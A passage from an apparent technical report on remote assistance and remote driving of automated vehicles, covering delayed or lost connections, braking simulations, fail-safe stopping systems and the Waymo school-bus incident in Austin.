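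Operators reply that the automated driving system (ADS) discards outdated advice. Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, wrote that the vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This reply is convincing when the ADS can detect what has changed, such as a cyclist entering the suggested path.

As with mistaken advice, the assurance is weaker when the change concerns what the ADS requested help with. For example, a car may be unable to interpret a police officer's gestures. The agent sees the officer wave the car through and tells it to proceed, but by the time the answer arrives the officer has raised a hand to stop it. The ADS will still avoid hitting the officer, but it may be unable to detect that the advice is out of date, because it cannot read the gestures. Waymo's November recall over traffic directed by hand suggests that such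 gestures have caused difficulty in practice. Markey's office also asked whether outdated video might explain the wrong advice in the school bus case, though it had no evidence of this.

A time limit on remote advice would catch some of these cases without requiring the ADS to understand the scene. May Mobility's letter mentions controls that stop its vehicles from executing expired commands, but not how soon a command expires. The right limit depends on the question. Advice about a parked lorry may stay valid for a minute, while advice about an officer's hand signal may stay valid for only a second or two, which is less time than many agents would need to give it.

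Stale advice does the least harm when the vehicle is stopped somewhere safe, because the vehicle can check the scene again before moving. Motional says its exchanges typically take place with the vehicle stationary or moving very slowly.

### Reducing the delay and its effects

One remedy is to use more than one mobile network. Fezeu and colleagues tested switching between two operators whenever the first one's uplink deteriorated. In their example, this kept the delay for a single camera below 100 ms, except when the signal dropped too suddenly for the software to react. Splitting each frame across both networks works less well because the whole frame must wait for the slower one. The researchers concluded that such measures shorten the periods of high delay but cannot fully make up for poor signal and frequent switches between base stations.

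A *predictive display* compensates for delay by drawing the car where it probably is now, based on its speed and the delay. In Brudnak's simulation, it reduced deviation from the path by 35% compared with driving under delay without it, but the deviation was still about 60% larger than with no delay. Musicant and colleagues found no overall benefit at a delay of 150 ms, and people using the display braked harder in two of the tasks, including a left turn across traffic. Their display also predicted only the car's own position, so a pedestrian who had just stepped out would not appear until the video arrived.

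Speed caps are cruder but more dependable. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured an average video delay of 202 ms from camera to screen on a converted Kia, with steering lags of up to 750 ms. They judged the car safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). Tesla's cap of 10 mph is a little stricter. At that speed, the car in the earlier calculation stops within 9 m, but if the video fell four seconds behind, it would travel 18 m before the agent saw the hazard. A cap therefore also needs a check on the connection. Steakley wrote that Tesla's software verifies the connection quality before it accepts commands.

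A low speed cap keeps the vehicle in the road for longer. At the 2 mph limit of Waymo's prompt, a car would need about 17 seconds to move 15 m out of a fast lane. In that time a vehicle approaching at 65 mph covers nearly half a kilometre, and its driver has to notice the Waymo and avoid it with no help from the remote agent.

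## What happens when the connection drops during a rescue

Radio links sometimes break completely. They can also become so slow that they are effectively lost, as during the four-second delays that Fezeu and colleagues recorded in Minneapolis.

The ADS keeps driving during remote assistance, so a lost connection only cuts off the advice. In remote driving, a person is steering and braking from elsewhere, so when the connection drops, the vehicle has to respond using only its onboard systems.

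Suppose an agent is remotely driving a car through city traffic at 50 km/h (31 mph), with another car close behind, when the link drops. Suppose also that no ADS can take over, either because the car never had one or because its ADS has failed.

### Four ways to respond

The car could keep driving in case the link returns. There is some reason to do this in a city, where many interruptions last a fraction of a second, but at 50 km/h the car covers 14 m every second with nobody watching the road. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, rule out driving on as an unreasonable risk. Every car still does so briefly, because it needs time to distinguish a short interruption from a real loss. A test car that Tang Chen (2015) describes in *Methods for Improving the Control of Teleoperated Vehicles* was meant to receive a command every 40 ms and treated the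 link as lost after five missed commands. That took 200 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 m.

Braking hard shortens the stopping distance, which protects whatever is in front, but the car may be hit from behind because the following driver sees no reason for it to stop. Brettin and colleagues compare this with fog, in which drivers expect sudden braking and can adapt to it, and with a shattered windscreen, after which the driver in front can still judge how hard to brake. When the connection drops, the following driver gets no warning and there is nobody in the car ahead to make that judgement.

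Braking gently after the connection drops gives the driver behind more time to react, but the car travels further before it stops. If it can't steer itself, it may also leave its lane, whether it straightens the wheels or holds them at their last angle. A British guide to remote operation, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), calls stopping in a straight line "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

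If the connection drops while an agent is driving a car remotely, the driver-assistance features found in many ordinary cars cannot safely take over. Automatic emergency braking doesn't drive the car. It only reacts to an imminent collision, and it may reduce the force of a crash without preventing it. Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping do part of the driving, but at Levels 1 and 2 they depend on a driver who watches both the road and the feature. The remote agent had that role and can't perform it without a connection. Only an on-board system that can stop the vehicle safely without supervision could take over.

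### Simulated braking with a car behind

Brettin and colleagues tested hard and gentle braking using the distances that real drivers leave between vehicles. Their data came from uniD, a set of drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. They selected pairs in which a car or van had clearly been following another vehicle for at least a second, and discarded pairs with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists close by. Each video frame of a pair became a starting scene, about 186,000 in all. In every scene, the vehicle in front lost its connection and braked to a stop, and the researchers counted how often the one behind hit it.

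The researchers modelled the following driver in two ways. In the *sudden braking model*, the driver brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s² after the reaction time, a rate the researchers chose as a compromise between ordinary and emergency braking. In the *intelligent driver model*, which traffic researchers use mainly to simulate traffic flow, the driver adjusts braking to the speed and the gap, up to the same limit, and often brakes more gently and for longer. Each range in the table runs from the lower of the two models' results to the higher.

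| Following driver's reaction time | Collisions if the front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by the distance the second car covers while its driver reacts. At 50 km/h, that is 14 m for a one-second reaction and 28 m for a two-second one. The lower hard-braking figures, which come from the sudden braking model, therefore roughly match the share of scenes in which the gap was shorter than the reaction time, which was about 8% for one second and about half for two seconds. Harder braking by both cars doesn't change this. When the researchers raised the deceleration to 6.5 m/s² for both, with a one-second reaction time and the intelligent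 driver model, the collision share was still about 10%.

If the front car brakes half as hard while the follower can still use the full 3.41 m/s², a two-second reaction shrinks the gap by only about 7 m. But the front car then needs 56 m to stop instead of 28 m, and it keeps moving for eight seconds instead of four with nobody steering. The simulation had nothing in front of the braking car, so it can't show how many collisions with things ahead would offset the rear-end collisions avoided.

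The results depend heavily on the assumed reaction time. Brettin and colleagues cite a study that used two seconds to cover the "overwhelming majority" of drivers, and an American road-design value of 2.5 seconds. Both values allow for slow drivers, so the typical driver is probably closer to the one-second row. Automatic emergency braking in the following car would also prevent or soften some of these collisions, but Brettin and colleagues left it out because they didn't know how many cars have it switched on.

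The percentages are shares of close-following scenes, not crash rates. A pair of cars that stayed together for several seconds contributed many nearly identical scenes. The researchers did not model steering, how often links fail, or how often a remotely driven car has someone close behind it, and they used only one stretch of road. The simulation comfortably supports their modest claim that rear-end collisions after a connection loss are too plausible for a company to simply specify "brake" and consider the problem solved.

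They also argue that these crashes would add to those that already happen, since human drivers rarely brake this hard without a visible reason, and that the injuries would be considerably worse if the vehicle behind were a lorry.

American robotaxi rescues, however, happen at much lower speeds. At Tesla's cap of 10 mph, a car stops within about 3 m when braking at 3.41 m/s² and within 6 m at half that rate. Gentle braking therefore adds only about 3 m to the stopping distance, and a car following at the same speed would hit it at no more than 10 mph. The simulation matters mainly for companies that want to drive cars remotely at the speed of traffic.

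In a slow rescue, the bigger problem is where the car stops. If the link drops while an agent is moving it from a traffic lane to the kerb, it can end up blocking both the lane and a cycle path. It has also stopped where the signal failed, so another request for help may not get through.

### Keeping the braking path clear

One way to prepare for a connection loss is to have the agent choose the stopping path in advance. Tang, Vetter and colleagues (2014) called this the *free corridor* in *Teleoperated road vehicles*. The corridor is the strip of road the car would cover if it braked to a standstill at that moment. Software draws it over the agent's video, and the agent has to drive so that the corridor never contains an obstacle. If the link drops, the car brakes along the corridor without having to interpret the scene.

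Tang Chen calculated the corridor from the car's speed, turning rate and tyre grip. On a straight, level road, its length is the braking distance plus the distance the car covers before it detects that the link has dropped. At 50 km/h, with 200 ms for detection and hard braking at 7 m/s², the corridor is about 17 m long. On a slippery road that allows only half that deceleration, the car needs about 30 m. An agent in an office can't feel the road surface, so a corridor drawn for a dry road could end 14 m too soon.

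The method brought the vehicle to a controlled stop along the predicted path, both in simulation and on a test car. The test car drove only in closed areas with no other traffic.

Choosing the length of the corridor is difficult. If the car brakes at only 1.7 m/s² for the sake of the driver behind, it needs a corridor of about 59 m at 50 km/h. Tang Chen gives the usual distance to the car in front in built-up areas as one second's travel, or about 15 m, so in traffic a 59 m corridor would nearly always contain another vehicle. Brettin and colleagues add that bends, roadworks and parked cars can make it impossible to keep a long corridor clear. A short corridor is easier to keep clear, but it requires the hard braking that caused so many collisions in their simulation.

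Tang Chen recognised the danger of a vehicle following too closely, which students and researchers on the project rated as a higher risk than the connection loss itself in a rough safety assessment. Tang Chen suggested braking more gently when there was room, with either the agent or sensors at the back of the car deciding when.

People can also step into a corridor that was empty when the link dropped. Brettin and colleagues point out that neither human drivers nor automated systems can see a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. A car that is braking gently could brake harder, but only if something on board detects the pedestrian, and a car already braking as hard as possible can do little more to avoid a collision.

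The corridor doesn't account for delay either. The signal's round trip in the Munich system averaged 138 ms but sometimes reached 445 ms, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 6 m. Tang Chen proposed combining the corridor with a predictive display, so that the corridor would start from the car's estimated present position.

In another method that Tang Chen describes, the agent draws and confirms a path section by section, and the car follows it by itself. If no new section arrives, the car stops at the end of the last one. The agent has to see far enough ahead to plan, and the car needs very accurate positioning.

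Later work in Munich gave the vehicle more to do. In *Safe Corridor* (2022), the vehicle returns to a safe state along a path the agent has implicitly planned whenever certain system requirements are not met, even if the connection has not dropped completely. *Steering Action-aware Adaptive Cruise Control for Teleoperated Driving* (Schimpe, Majstorovic and Diermeyer, 2022) describes software that can override the agent's speed. The software samples the paths the agent might steer next and limits the speed so that the car could still stop safely on the riskiest one. It prevented a one-tenth-scale vehicle from crashing when the agent's commands would have caused a collision. For this to work in a full-sized car, the car would need to detect obstacles reliably, which is part of what it needs to drive itself.

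### How often links fail

Tang Chen lists several ordinary reasons why mobile links fail. Tunnels and remote areas have poor reception, a base station's range shrinks when many people use it, and a moving car must keep switching from one station to the next. Fezeu and colleagues found in Minneapolis that network delay for video rose by about 86% during such switches.

Testouri and colleagues sent 85,068 packets of data over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg City and lost none. That is encouraging for one district, but a short test can easily miss a rare loss of connection.

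For *Towards Reliable Connectivity*, Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen (2025) collected more revealing data over three days of driving around Copenhagen at up to 50 km/h. They carried equipment for two mobile operators and two satellite networks, Starlink and OneWeb, and sent a packet in each direction every 2 ms. The table gives the share of uplink packets that took more than half a second or never arrived. The uplink matters most here because it carries the video.

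| Network | City centre | Forest road |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile operator A | 0.006% | 4.3% |
| Mobile operator B | 0.001% | 26.7% |
| Starlink | 15% | 49% |
| OneWeb | 22% | 61% |
| Both mobile operators | under 0.01% | over 1% |
| Operator A and Starlink | under 0.01% | under 1% |
| Starlink and OneWeb | 2% | 40% |

Operator A's figure amounts to about 0.2 seconds per hour of driving in the city and two and a half minutes on the forest road, where operator B's amounts to 16 minutes. The city had about 15 base stations per square kilometre, whereas each operator had only one within two kilometres of the forest road. Most robotaxis work in places more like the city, but lorries on long rural routes may not.

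The mobile links in the forest never disappeared entirely, but at times the uplink carried almost nothing. Operator A's downlink still delivered practically every packet to the vehicle within half a second. In such a place, an agent's commands would keep reaching the car while the video reached the agent late or not at all. A car that checks only whether commands are arriving, as Tang Chen's did, would not detect this, so it also needs to check the age of the video the agent is seeing.

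### Why a second network helps but is not enough

The usual remedy is to send every packet over two networks and use whichever copy arrives first. In central Copenhagen, the slowest 0.01% of uplink packets took at least 476 ms on one mobile operator and 334 ms on the other. When both were used, the slowest 0.01% took at least 156 ms.

A second network should also prevent needless emergency stops. On operator A's downlink in the city, one packet in a thousand took longer than 214 ms, so a car that waits only 200 ms before treating the link as lost could sometimes brake hard because of a brief delay. With both operators, only one packet in 10,000 took longer than 52 ms. Since every hard stop risks a collision from behind, preventing these stops may be the most useful thing a second network does in a city.

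The benefit depends on the two links failing at different times. In the forest, Starlink was unavailable for 49% of uplink packets and OneWeb for 61%. If the failures had been unrelated, the links would have failed together about 30% of the time. They actually did so 40% of the time, presumably because the same trees blocked both. In the city, they failed together 2% of the time, slightly less than the 3% expected by chance.

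Different kinds of network are less likely to share a weakness. Operator A with Starlink was the only pair that delivered 99% of uplink packets within half a second on the forest road. But the OneWeb satellite link dropped out for more than 20 seconds after one right-angle turn between city buildings. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* describes sending video over both 5G and short-range roadside radio. Parts of the route had no roadside equipment, so the car had only the 5G link there.

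These results probably overstate the performance of the combined links. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues recorded each network separately and afterwards picked the faster copy of each packet, although they cite earlier tests in which live systems performed similarly. *Multi-Connectivity Solutions for Rural Areas* (2024), which also combines two mobile operators with Starlink, describes its set-up as showing the upper limit of such combinations' performance.

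Neither kind of test covers a failure in the vehicle's computer or at the operations centre. Both copies of a packet normally start at that same computer and finish at that same centre, so a fault in either place can cut off every network at once. A power failure or natural disaster can also take down several mobile networks together. A second network makes connection loss rarer, but a remotely driven car still needs a safe response for when both links fail.

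## What the vehicle must be able to do without a connection

When every link to the remote agent is down, only the vehicle can bring itself to a stop, and it may have to do so in the place where it asked for help. Leon Brettin, Nayel Salem, Ole Hans and Markus Maurer, in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), describe a circular dependency in which the vehicle relies on a person because its automated driving system can't cope, then relies on that same system if it loses contact with that person.

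### The construction-site example

In one example, an automated car reaches a construction site that its automated driving system (ADS) can't drive through alone. The car calls a remote agent. The agent guides it through the site, either with advice or by driving it remotely. At the far end, the agent disconnects and the ADS drives on.

If the link fails in the third step, while the car is among the cones, the agent can no longer guide it, and the ADS is somewhere it could not handle without help. Brettin, Salem and colleagues call this an undefined state, because nobody has specified what the car will do. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it, as in the earlier braking simulations.

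The four researchers see a dilemma in relying on the ADS to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the site is inside the ODD, the makers designed the ADS to drive there, so the agent's help is unnecessary. If the site is outside the ODD, the help is necessary, but the ADS must then make the emergency stop in a place nobody designed it for.

SAE's J3016 doesn't settle this question. Leaving the ODD normally triggers the fallback, but the car in the example had already left its ODD when the link failed, so there was no later exit to trigger it. For a link that fails during remote driving, J3016 refers to a failure mitigation strategy, which it doesn't treat as reaching a minimal risk condition.

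The first half of the dilemma is weaker because an ADS can get stuck even inside its ODD. In SAE's example of the empty bag, the car has stopped safely and needs help only to continue. The operators say the same about remote help in general.

An ADS that can't drive through a place might well be able to stop in it, though the second half seems to assume otherwise. Stopping is usually easier. To get through a construction site, a car has to work out which row of cones marks its lane, whether temporary signs override the painted lines, and when a worker with a stop sign is letting traffic go. To stop, it mainly has to detect what is around it and brake without hitting anything or surprising the driver behind.

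Brettin, Salem and colleagues argue that stopping outside the operational design domain (ODD) has an unpredictable outcome unless the automated driving system (ADS) has been designed for it, though they don't claim it is impossible. A manufacturer can address this by specifying the ability to stop separately from the ability to drive, and then demonstrating it. J3016 allows this because its definition of an ODD applies to a driving automation system "or feature thereof", so a stopping feature could have a wider ODD than the driving feature.

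### Remote help only where the vehicle can stop alone

This dilemma leads to the proposal of a *teleoperation ODD*, a separate set of conditions in which a company may use remote assistance or remote driving. It would include only conditions in which the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. Companies now usually choose areas mainly by measuring the mobile network. Those measurements would still show where remote help is likely to work, but the vehicle's safety would no longer depend on them.

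If the vehicle can always stop by itself, the safety argument for the remote-driving link is also simpler, because ordinary quality management is enough for the link. Otherwise, the link would need an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. Carmakers assign these levels to functions whose failure could hurt people, and the level determines how rigorously they must develop the function. A remote-driving company could hardly meet such a requirement for phone masts that it does not own or control.

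Brettin, Salem and colleagues illustrate the idea with a motorway that has a limit of 80 km/h (50 mph).

| Weather | Can the ADS drive? | Can the vehicle stop safely without a link? | Is teleoperation allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Snow | No | Not assured | No |

In summer, the authorities could permit the vehicle to use this road. The ADS would drive in the sun, and an agent would take over when it rained. Snow is very unlikely in summer, and the vehicle could still stop if snow began to fall. In winter, the authorities might refuse permission because snow would often put the vehicle outside the ODDs of both the ADS and the agent.

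In the row for rain, the proposal requires something on board that can stop the car safely in rain, even though the ADS can't drive in it. In the row for snow, a skilled remote driver might manage well, but the rule forbids remote driving because a lost link would leave the car with no dependable way to stop. The car's ability to stop safely without a connection therefore limits when it can be driven remotely, however skilled the remote driver is.

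A vehicle can also cross either boundary without anyone noticing. The ADS may fail to register that it has left its ODD, as Waymo's cars may have done at closed ramps, and an agent may drive out of the teleoperation ODD by mistake. In response, the proposal only requires that something monitor the boundary. It leaves open the possibility of crossing on purpose, for example to rescue people in a natural disaster, when staying put could be worse.

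The four researchers concede that a vehicle with such a stopping system is in effect a Level 4 vehicle, because it has no driver to fall back on. The label is debatable, since J3016 reserves its upper levels for sustained driving and a stopping system might drive for only a few seconds. Even so, companies that see teleoperation as a way round the difficulties of Level 4 must still build a system that perceives the road and stops without supervision, though it need not drive everywhere their customers want to go. BSI Flex 1886, the British guide quoted earlier, similarly calls for "on-board self-driving capabilities", at least for stopping after the link fails.

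One of the four, Hans, works for Vay, a company that develops and operates remotely driven vehicles. Vay could gain or lose from the proposal, which would restrict where such a company may drive but spare it from having to prove that its radio link never fails. The researchers built no stopping system and tested no vehicle, so their argument establishes what a company should have to show, but not how hard it is to show.

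### From a straight stop to the shoulder

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of a standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, describes the aim as stopping in the safest achievable way rather than the quickest. The manoeuvre may break traffic rules, for instance by ending in a traffic lane. Once it has begun, the automated driving system can't return to normal driving on its own.

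The standard distinguishes three types. The needs in the table combine the standard with a Japanese study of sensor failures.

| Type | What the vehicle does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Slows down without following the lane | Working brakes and detection of vehicles and obstacles ahead and behind |
| In-lane stop | Slows down while keeping to its lane | All of the above, plus steering and a view of the lane markings |
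| Shoulder stop | Changes lanes if necessary and stops outside the traffic | All of the above, plus a view of the shoulder and the lanes in between |

A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes a hierarchy of stopping places that extends beyond the shoulder. It runs from stopping in place, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department.

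Driving on to a stopping place out of traffic isn't always the right choice. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two contrasting examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault can drive to the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar may do best to stop at once. After a broken axle or a failed steering or braking actuator, stopping in the vehicle's path may be the safest or only option, according to *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), a paper from an industry consortium.

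*Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a study from Keio University in Japan, identifies which types of stop a car can no longer make when particular sensors fail. The modelled car has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. Without the front camera, it can't see lane markings, so it should neither change lanes nor try to follow its own, and can only stop in a straight line. Without the right-hand camera, it can't judge the shoulder (the study assumes traffic drives on the right), but it can still stop in its lane. If the lidar and a radar covering the same area both fail, the car can't sense what is in that area.

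The researchers' software then places an imaginary vehicle in the blind area and plans around it. In one simulation, an automated car travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph) lost its lidar and front radars when the vehicle ahead was 100 m away. The software treated that vehicle as stopped at its last known position. Another car was approaching from behind at 27 m/s, so the software alternated between braking and holding speed to give that driver time to react. The automated car stopped 1.3 m short of the imaginary vehicle.

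That margin is narrow, although the assumption about the vehicle ahead was deliberately pessimistic. However, the simulation made the task easier by giving the software a correct list of the failed sensors. A real car would have to detect the failures itself, and a sensor that sends plausible but wrong data is harder to identify than one that sends none. The study also covered only three motorway scenarios.

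The manoeuvres need working hardware and electrical power as well as sensors. An ordinary electronic braking system needs power to control a straight stop. Stopping on the shoulder also requires steering, computing and sensing to keep working until the vehicle is out of traffic. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) describes an electronic steering system with two motors. If one motor fails and turns freely, the other may provide all the force the car needs, or only enough for gentler driving. If both motors share a power supply that fails, the car cannot steer, even if its sensors detect the shoulder perfectly.

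The published part of the ISO standard has test procedures for only the two simplest stops, straight and in-lane. It applies to light vehicles, not driverless lorries, and does not cover how an ADS detects failures or decides to begin the manoeuvre. ISO registered a second part, on shoulder stops, as a project in August 2024, and *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) still describes it as a draft.

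### A separate system for stopping

Brettin, Salem and colleagues would give the manoeuvre to a dedicated system, while ISO treats it as a function of the ADS. The disagreement is partly about terms, since ISO calls a separate stopping function a failure mitigation strategy. The practical question is how much the normal driving software and the stopping system share, because a fault in a shared part can disable both.

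The most developed example is Safe Halt, from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. As Stolte and colleagues describe it, the normal driving software plans an emergency path and a maximum speed for each point on it while everything is still working. Separate sensors monitor the path for obstacles. If the normal software can no longer keep the vehicle safe, a selector switches control to Safe Halt, which follows the path and adjusts the vehicle's speed to avoid a collision.

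In *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, Ackermann (2023) developed the safe halt system's radar and ultrasonic sensing and integrated the system into the project's prototype vehicles. The design should cope well with a crashed main computer or a failed camera, as long as the selector keeps working and the health checks detect the fault.

Safe Halt is less well suited to the construction site. Its sensors are independent, but its path comes from the normal driving software, which could not make sense of the site and might plan a path through the wrong gap in the cones. Radar should stop the car before it hits a barrier or an excavator, but it might not detect a trench, and it can't show that the lane the car is entering now carries oncoming traffic. A dedicated stopping system thus protects against broken equipment much better than against a misread road, unless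 it also has its own way of choosing where to stop.

While the link is working, the agent understands the site and could supply some of what is missing by approving a stopping path a few metres at a time, much as in the Munich free corridor. Brettin, Salem and colleagues doubt that approved paths are enough, because the agent normally has to watch the vehicle follow them and stop it if something goes wrong. Separate obstacle detection like Safe Halt's could take over part of that job. The combination would still need testing, and it would work only while the site matched what the agent had last seen.

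*Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for a car that may lose any or all of its electronics. While the electronics work, they keep planning an emergency stop for the current surroundings and storing its settings in hydraulic and mechanical parts. If the power fails, those parts carry out the latest stop "blindly". This design addresses a common-cause failure that would defeat Safe Halt, but the car cannot react to anyone who steps out afterwards.

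*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) ranks several responses to faults, from a detour to a comfortable stop to an emergency stop. In the last, used after several faults, the vehicle brakes as quickly as it can without checking its surroundings. The concept's designers assume that the vehicle is then immediately in a safe state. A mathematical proof that the system always reaches that state can't show that the state is safe, and the braking simulations give reason to doubt that it is when someone is following closely. Brettin, Salem and their co-authors would not count such braking as a minimal risk manoeuvre, because the vehicle does not take its surroundings into account.

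### What a company would have to show

To show convincingly that its vehicle can handle a construction site without a connection, a company could deliberately cut the link at many points in many closed-off sites, at the highest speed it permits, and record what the vehicle hit and where it ended up. Testing only at the entrance would not be enough, because the vehicle may stop easily there but badly 50 m further in, where the lane narrows and workers are on foot.

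The demonstration is much easier at low speed, because the car needs only a few metres to stop and the on-board system has far less road to judge. It is also easier for remote assistance than for remote driving, because the ADS is still driving when the link drops. Brettin, Salem and colleagues reasonably apply their rule to both in the same way, but a company that gives only advice, and only to cars moving at walking pace, should find the rule much easier to satisfy.

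The risk where the vehicle stops must also be acceptable. Kröger and Brettin stress that even the least risky stop available, for example in a live motorway lane, may carry more risk than anyone should accept. They suggest keeping vehicles out of places where the manoeuvre would end in such a stop, even if the ADS can drive there well. This is stricter than requiring only that the vehicle can stop, and it could rule out long motorway works with no shoulder and possibly some ordinary bridges and tunnels.

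### When stopping harms other people

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that a good stop often doesn't end the danger, although this report has so far treated it as if it does. A stationary vehicle may be very unlikely to crash and still block an ambulance or force other drivers to swerve. They conclude that vehicles need human guidance, because the usual response of slowing and stopping doesn't account for what the people around the vehicle need.

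Remote help can improve safety as well as keep trips going. If a driverless taxi stops across a fire station's exit, the delay endangers whoever is waiting for the fire engine. The vehicle could still satisfy the teleoperation ODD by making a perfectly controlled stop there. An agent who moves it after one minute instead of ten reduces the danger, but a count of the vehicle's own collisions would not include that benefit.

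The incidents that Tandon and colleagues collected provide less evidence about remote help than their conclusion might suggest. Their table has 11 entries from news reports, hearings and city documents. One concerns a food delivery robot. In four others, a vehicle caused trouble by moving when it should have stayed still or kept away, such as one that drove off from a police stop. Tandon and colleagues also describe a pedestrian pinned under a tyre, apparently in the Cruise crash, and say the car's sudden stop made the harm worse, although the car began dragging the pedestrian only when it set off again.

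That leaves six entries in which a driverless car stopped badly. They show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or how many crashes the same stopping behaviour prevented. The researchers acknowledge that their sample is small and that inconsistent reporting makes a complete count impossible.

The table also lists an area for improvement for each incident, and none of the 11 is remote assistance. Nearly all are on-board skills, such as detecting emergency vehicles, understanding spoken instructions and choosing a place to pull over that doesn't block a lane or ramp. Much of the human guidance the researchers want would come from people at the scene, and a car needs no radio link to obey a police officer's hand signal.

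Remote help is useful once a driverless vehicle has stopped in the way, but it would be more useful for the vehicle to pull over somewhere better. Police and fire crews have had to contact remote staff or disable the automation by hand. Tandon and colleagues think better remote tools could spare crews some of this work, but they also note that going through remote staff takes time and adds steps when crews have only seconds to spare.

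Moving a stopped vehicle can also make things worse. Kröger and Brettin point out that the connection may fail halfway through the move, or that a damaged vehicle may swerve into a faster lane. An agent might have to choose between leaving the vehicle in an unacceptable place and taking an unacceptable risk to move it. So the vehicle must be able to stop on its own during the rescue as much as before it. Kröger and Brettin still expect outside help to remain indispensable while private automated cars are new, a judgement that draws on structured brainstorming with up to eight participants.

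On-board skills are improving, but they will not remove the need for people soon. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures nearly 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide, much faster than a remote exchange. At that accuracy, a car would still misread about one gesture in 33, and the tests used a limited set of standard gestures in controlled conditions, without the smoke or bad weather of many emergencies. A remote agent might do better with an officer who improvises, but the researchers don't compare the two, and the agent would also depend on the car's cameras to see the officer.

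## When the remote person gives the wrong answer

A remote agent can give a wrong answer even when the connection is good, the reply is quick and the vehicle has stopped safely. In the best-documented case, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was behaving correctly until an agent gave the wrong answer to a question it had sent.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms (hinged signs on the driver's side) were out. In Texas, drivers approaching such a bus must stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

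The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by another car. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and no crash occurred.

This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which the board still marked as preliminary in September 2026. NTSB seems to have published nothing later on the case. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not come before 2027.

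Before the agent replied, the car was uncertain and stationary, as it should have been while children were boarding. The reply gave it permission to move. On the evidence so far, a failed connection would probably have been safer than that reply. The car might then have waited until the stop arms went in, or it might have decided by itself whether to move, as McNamara says Waymo's cars usually do.

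The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at old video, but neither seems likely. The office reported that Waymo's overseas agents need only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan. The stop arms were out for the whole exchange, so even video several seconds old should have shown them.

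### The software fault that came first

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months by then, for a different reason. The ADS is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions.

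The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped at a side street, then drove round the front of a bus and down its far side, close to pupils getting off. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of the bus's way over staying still while the bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out.

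That remedy works only if the ADS registers that the signals are active. In Austin, the car apparently accepted an agent's answer that they were not, which would have removed its reason to stay.

It is unclear how often this has happened. The Austin school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars in the autumn of 2025. The Robot Report says five of them came after Waymo had told the district that an update would solve the problem, and one involved a pupil who was still in the road. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. According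 to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March.

Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published how many of the later incidents followed an agent's answer. If many did, better software for recognising buses would solve only part of the problem. If the January case was the only one, remote error has played a small part.

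### What the ADS can check

The companies' assurance that the ADS rejects unsafe advice is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others.

| The agent's advice | What the ADS can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Take this path round the lorry" | Whether anything is in the path or about to enter it | The path leads into a closed road |
| "That object is an empty bag" | Whether the object moves, and roughly how big it is | The bag is full of rubble |
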